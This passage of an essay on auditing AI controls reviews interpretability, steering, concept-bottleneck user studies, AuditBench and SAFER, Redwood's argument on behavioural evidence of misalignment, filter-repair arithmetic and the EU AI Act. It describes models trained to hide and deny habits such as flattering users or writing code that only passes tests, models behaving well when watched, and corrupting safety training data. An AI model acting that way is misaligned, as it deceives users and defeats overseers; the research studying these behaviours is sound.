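*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared each block's contribution with its effect in two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. To measure a block's effect, Nadaf replaced its output on the preferred reply with its output on the rejected one and recorded how far the score moved. The rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM, so a large contribution did not predict a large effect. In one Skywork test, a block in the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.60, but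 replacing its output had almost no effect, while replacing the output of a block in the first layer moved the score by 30.31.

Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, where other paths make up for a missing late block. That can't fully explain the result for the last layer, because almost nothing comes after it. Perhaps the last block adds about the same amount to good and bad replies, so swapping its outputs changes little. The averages also come from only three pairs of replies per model, and the individual correlations range from −0.445 to 0.125.

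The blocks have no labels, so this experiment tests how attribution is calculated, not whether labels are accurate. It also applies only partly to SARM, whose features feed directly into the score. But an auditor who decomposes a middle layer of an ordinary reward model into features would face the same problem.

Nadaf also tested named directions by adding them to Skywork's activations. All six raised the score, including "confidence" and "hedging", which are nearly opposites. In two pairs of test replies, Skywork had scored the more confident version lower. Two pairs are very few, but the conflict between these results suggests that the directions share something their names don't describe, such as a general resemblance to good replies.

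An auditor therefore needs more than one successful edit to check a label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recommend testing a feature at several strengths, alone and together with others, and against random directions that distort the activations equally. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, steering at one strength with a feature labelled as an AI disclaimer made the model speak as a collective "we".

### Predicting side effects before steering

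An auditor would prefer to know about side effects before anyone applies a control. For a small push of size $\alpha$ along a direction $d$, a later feature $j$ changes by roughly

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla u_j^\top d,$$

where $\nabla u_j$ is the direction in which that feature is most sensitive. A push that overlaps with many such directions should disturb many features.

Duan's June 2026 work on predicting steering side effects is based on this idea. The predictors included how crowded the dictionary is around a feature, which other features tend to be active with it, and how broadly it affects the output vocabulary. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual number of disturbed features ranged from 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B to 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, features predicted to have few side effects disturbed about a quarter fewer other features, relative to their effect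 on the output, than features predicted to have many.

The best single predictor differed between models. When Duan repeated the Llama test with a dictionary four times as large, prediction still worked, but screening now selected features with more consistent effects and no longer reduced side effects. An auditor would therefore have to recalibrate the method for every model and dictionary. Khan and colleagues found a similar limit on Qwen3 8B, where the geometry of the dictionary predicted whether a feature would steer at all, but not which of the responsive features needed more strength.

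None of these predictions uses a label. An auditor could calculate a dense vector's overlap with other directions and its direct effect on the vocabulary too, so much of the advance warning comes from access to the model's internals, whether or not the control is readable. Duan counts disturbed features without assessing whether the disturbance matters, so ten small changes in punctuation would look worse than one change that made the model give dangerous medical advice.

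### Whether people find more faults

The most direct evidence comes from people who use concept bottleneck models. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two experiments with 705 participants. In one, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, they judged which of two species a sparrow belonged to. Each person classified ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them. Some participants worked alone, and some saw only the model's answer. Others saw the answer and six concepts, such as "time pressure" or "striped chest", and one of these groups could change the concepts.

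| Accuracy | No model | Answer only | Answer and concepts | Concepts that people could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

Showing concepts raised accuracy by only two or three points over showing the answer alone, and neither difference was statistically significant. The emails that the model got wrong matter more to an auditor. On those, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. This is good evidence that readable parts can help people resist a model's mistakes, though the result only just reached statistical significance.

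But people missed most of the wrong concepts. They changed 22% of the wrong ones in the emails and 33% in the bird pictures, and they also changed 9% and 5% of the correct ones. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. Without these people, accuracy on the sparrows rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone. The people who used the concepts may have been more attentive, but excluding the inactive participants made no such difference for emails. Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help most when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to see.

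*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two smaller studies, neither of which found a significant gain in accuracy. In one, 12 people with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions with help from a model that used 22 concepts. In the other, 104 people played blackjack. Concepts brought people's decisions closer to the model's, but their trust was sometimes misplaced, and agreeing with a model doesn't help an auditor when the model is wrong. Similarly, participants in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study became worse at catching large mistakes when they saw a formula's weights.

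The people in these studies judged one case at a time. Professional auditors look for patterns across thousands of cases and can test their suspicions, so the studies may understate what readable parts offer them. Six concepts that anyone can see in a photo are also much easier to check than 192 active features in a reward model.

### Keeping the opaque control and auditing it separately

A developer could instead keep the most effective control and give the auditor other tools. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested the simplest version of this, in which the auditor can only submit inputs and see predictions. Liu and Yang trained both readable models, such as logistic regression, and opaque models, such as neural networks, to predict death or disability after a stroke. They then planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, for example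 by making a risk factor appear protective. GPT-6 Astra audited every copy three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits.

All three failures involved the same flaw in a logistic regression. The auditor couldn't see that model's coefficients, so the result doesn't show whether reading them would have helped. For two neural networks without planted flaws, Liu and Yang compared audits with and without access to the weights. The auditor's written approximation explained 95.1% of the variation in the network's predictions with access and 94.7% without.

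The auditor also reported many problems that didn't matter. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a predetermined test. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. The planted flaw came first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful audits, which would save a reader much of the sorting. However, the auditor's instructions listed the three kinds of problem to look for, and a script written for those kinds found every flaw, so an unexpected kind of flaw would be a harder test.

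In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to auditing a chatbot. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden habits, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and to deny them. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version and made ten guesses about its hidden habit. When it could only talk with the target, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best extra tool, which used another model to write many fragments of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. This tool needed no access to the target's internals.

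SAE features gave little benefit overall, though they sometimes provided a useful lead. For one set of models, they raised the success rate at finding a bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16 by drawing the investigator's attention to features about regulation. Two tools that only generated prompts reached 15 in 16. In another case, the features correctly pointed to the format of programming problems, but the investigator didn't know what to try next. It asked general coding questions and missed the model's hidden habit of writing answers that only passed the tests.

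Human teams have done better in at least one such exercise, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. In the fireside chat *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says the teams with interpretability tools won. Nanda calls the comparison a bit unfair, because researchers had spent a year getting good at using SAEs but had made no similar effort on methods that use only a model's behaviour.

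An auditor can also use readable features to inspect the data behind an opaque control. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary reward model on about 102,000 pairs of replies, then trained an SAE on its activations. They looked for features that were much more active on either the preferred or the rejected replies, and kept 32 that GPT-4o rated highly relevant to safety. They used these features to rank the pairs by how much safer the preferred reply looked than the rejected one.

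To test the ranking, they changed the training data and trained new reward models. In one test, they swapped the preferred and rejected replies in the 5% of pairs with the greatest apparent safety advantage. In another, they removed the pairs with the least. The table gives scores for a model with 3 billion parameters:

| How they chose the pairs | Safety, 5% swapped | Chat, 5% swapped | Safety, 4% removed |
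|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled features | 75.1 | 90.5 | 96.5 |
| The reward model's own scores | 81.1 | 54.5 | 94.5 |
| At random | 93.9 | 84.6 | 94.3 |
| No change to the data | 94.9 | 89.1 | 94.9 |

Swapping the pairs chosen by features damaged safety but not ordinary chat, so the features had identified the data from which the model learned about safety. An auditor could use the features to decide which pairs to examine first, but an attacker could also use them to corrupt the data unnoticed. Cleaning the data had a much smaller effect, a gain of at most 1.6 points over five removal rates. Shi and colleagues did not try ranking the pairs with an unlabelled safety direction, which might have worked equally well.

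The top-ranked feature also shows why an auditor shouldn't rely on a label alone. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful material, yet it was more active on the preferred replies. This is probably because safe replies often name the harm they refuse to help with, but an auditor who took the label literally would conclude that the reward model favours harm.

### Whether evidence has to come from behaviour

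Suppose a labelled feature for deception becomes active whenever a model discusses its own oversight, but nobody has caught the model deceiving anyone. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that this finding would rarely persuade a company to withdraw the model, because acting on it would be expensive and the decision-makers would have to trust a technique few of them understand. A transcript of the model sabotaging someone's work is much easier to understand.

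This argument is about what will convince people, which can differ from what is true. Redwood Research accepts that internal evidence can still lead investigators to an input that produces bad behaviour and help them decide whether sabotage was deliberate. A company could also commit in advance to responding to certain internal signals. Staff who find the evidence convincing could take precautions in the meantime, as long as these aren't burdensome.

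Behavioural evidence may never appear if a model behaves well whenever someone might be watching. Evidence from the model's internals could then be the only warning, however unpersuasive. But someone would still have to show that the warning was reliable, for instance by testing the method on models with known hidden habits. Nanda similarly argues that researchers should test the belief that methods using a model's internals are safer by checking whether those methods work better on new kinds of data.

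The argument is weakest for controls whose whole mechanism is readable. If a keyword filter has no rule for a certain chemical, an auditor can prove from the rules alone that a request naming only that chemical will get through. Running the filter would add little. Labelled features don't allow such proofs, because the labels themselves need testing.

### When easier repair outweighs a worse start

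Audits can change which control is better, because a control that starts out worse may be easier to fix. Suppose an opaque filter misses 5% of harmful requests and a readable one misses 8%, with equal false positive rates. An audit then repairs a tenth of the opaque filter's misses and half of the readable filter's. For every 1,000 harmful requests:

| | Opaque filter | Readable filter |
|---|---|---|
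| Missed before the audit | 50 | 80 |
| Repaired | 5 | 40 |
| Missed after the audit | 45 | 40 |

The readable filter now misses 4%, compared with 4.5% for the opaque one. In general, if an audit repairs a share $a_R$ of the readable filter's misses and $a_O$ of the opaque filter's, the readable filter ends up better when

$$0.08\,(1 - a_R) < 0.05\,(1 - a_O).$$

The result depends most on the assumption that an audit repairs only a tenth of the opaque filter's misses. If it repaired a fifth, both filters would miss 4%. An audit could reach a fifth if tests found 40% of the misses and retraining fixed half of those. If it repairs only a tenth, it must repair at least 44% of the readable filter's misses for the readable filter to miss less than the opaque one.

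No experiment has measured these shares for filters. Participants in Bogani and colleagues' studies changed between 22% and 33% of wrong concepts. Repairs at those rates would leave the readable filter with 54 to 62 misses, more than the opaque filter's 45. But auditors might do much better, because one corrected rule applies to every later message it covers. Opaque filters can also improve. After retraining, Anthropic's Fable 5 classifier blocked almost every use of a reported technique. For the opaque filter, a repair share of a tenth may therefore be too low for a developer who can retrain it, but about right for an outside auditor who can't.

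The example also assumes that repairs cause no new errors. A new rule or a retrained classifier may block additional harmless messages, and in a concept bottleneck model, even changing a concept to its correct value can produce a wrong answer.

The timing of the audit also matters. The readable filter lets through 30 more harmful requests per 1,000 before the audit and 5 fewer afterwards. With steady traffic, it would have to run six times as long after the audit as before it to make up for the early losses. A developer who can audit the filter before release avoids those losses.

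### What the law requires

The EU AI Act does not require a readable mechanism. For systems it classifies as high-risk, such as many that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, override its output, and stop it. Other articles require technical documentation, records of the system's operation, and testing.

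A provider could in principle meet these requirements with an opaque model, good documentation and separate tools for interpreting its output. The tools would have to work well enough for the overseers to do their job, so a written policy that doesn't help anyone interpret the output wouldn't be enough. The Act partly covers all four audit tasks but doesn't require the control itself to have named parts.

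These high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cooley says the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the Act still sets rules according to risk.

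Many of the controls in the earlier sections fall outside the high-risk rules. A steering vector that reduces flattery in a general chatbot doesn't make the chatbot high-risk. Under separate rules, developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most capable ones must also test them for serious risks, but these rules don't require readable controls either.

The law gives more weight to explanation when a system affects a particular person. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to a clear explanation of the role that certain high-risk systems played in decisions that seriously affect them. EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions. In February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that handing over a complex formula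 does not satisfy that right. The company has to explain how it used the person's data in terms they can understand. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A company can find this out even for an opaque model by changing one input at a time and running the model again.
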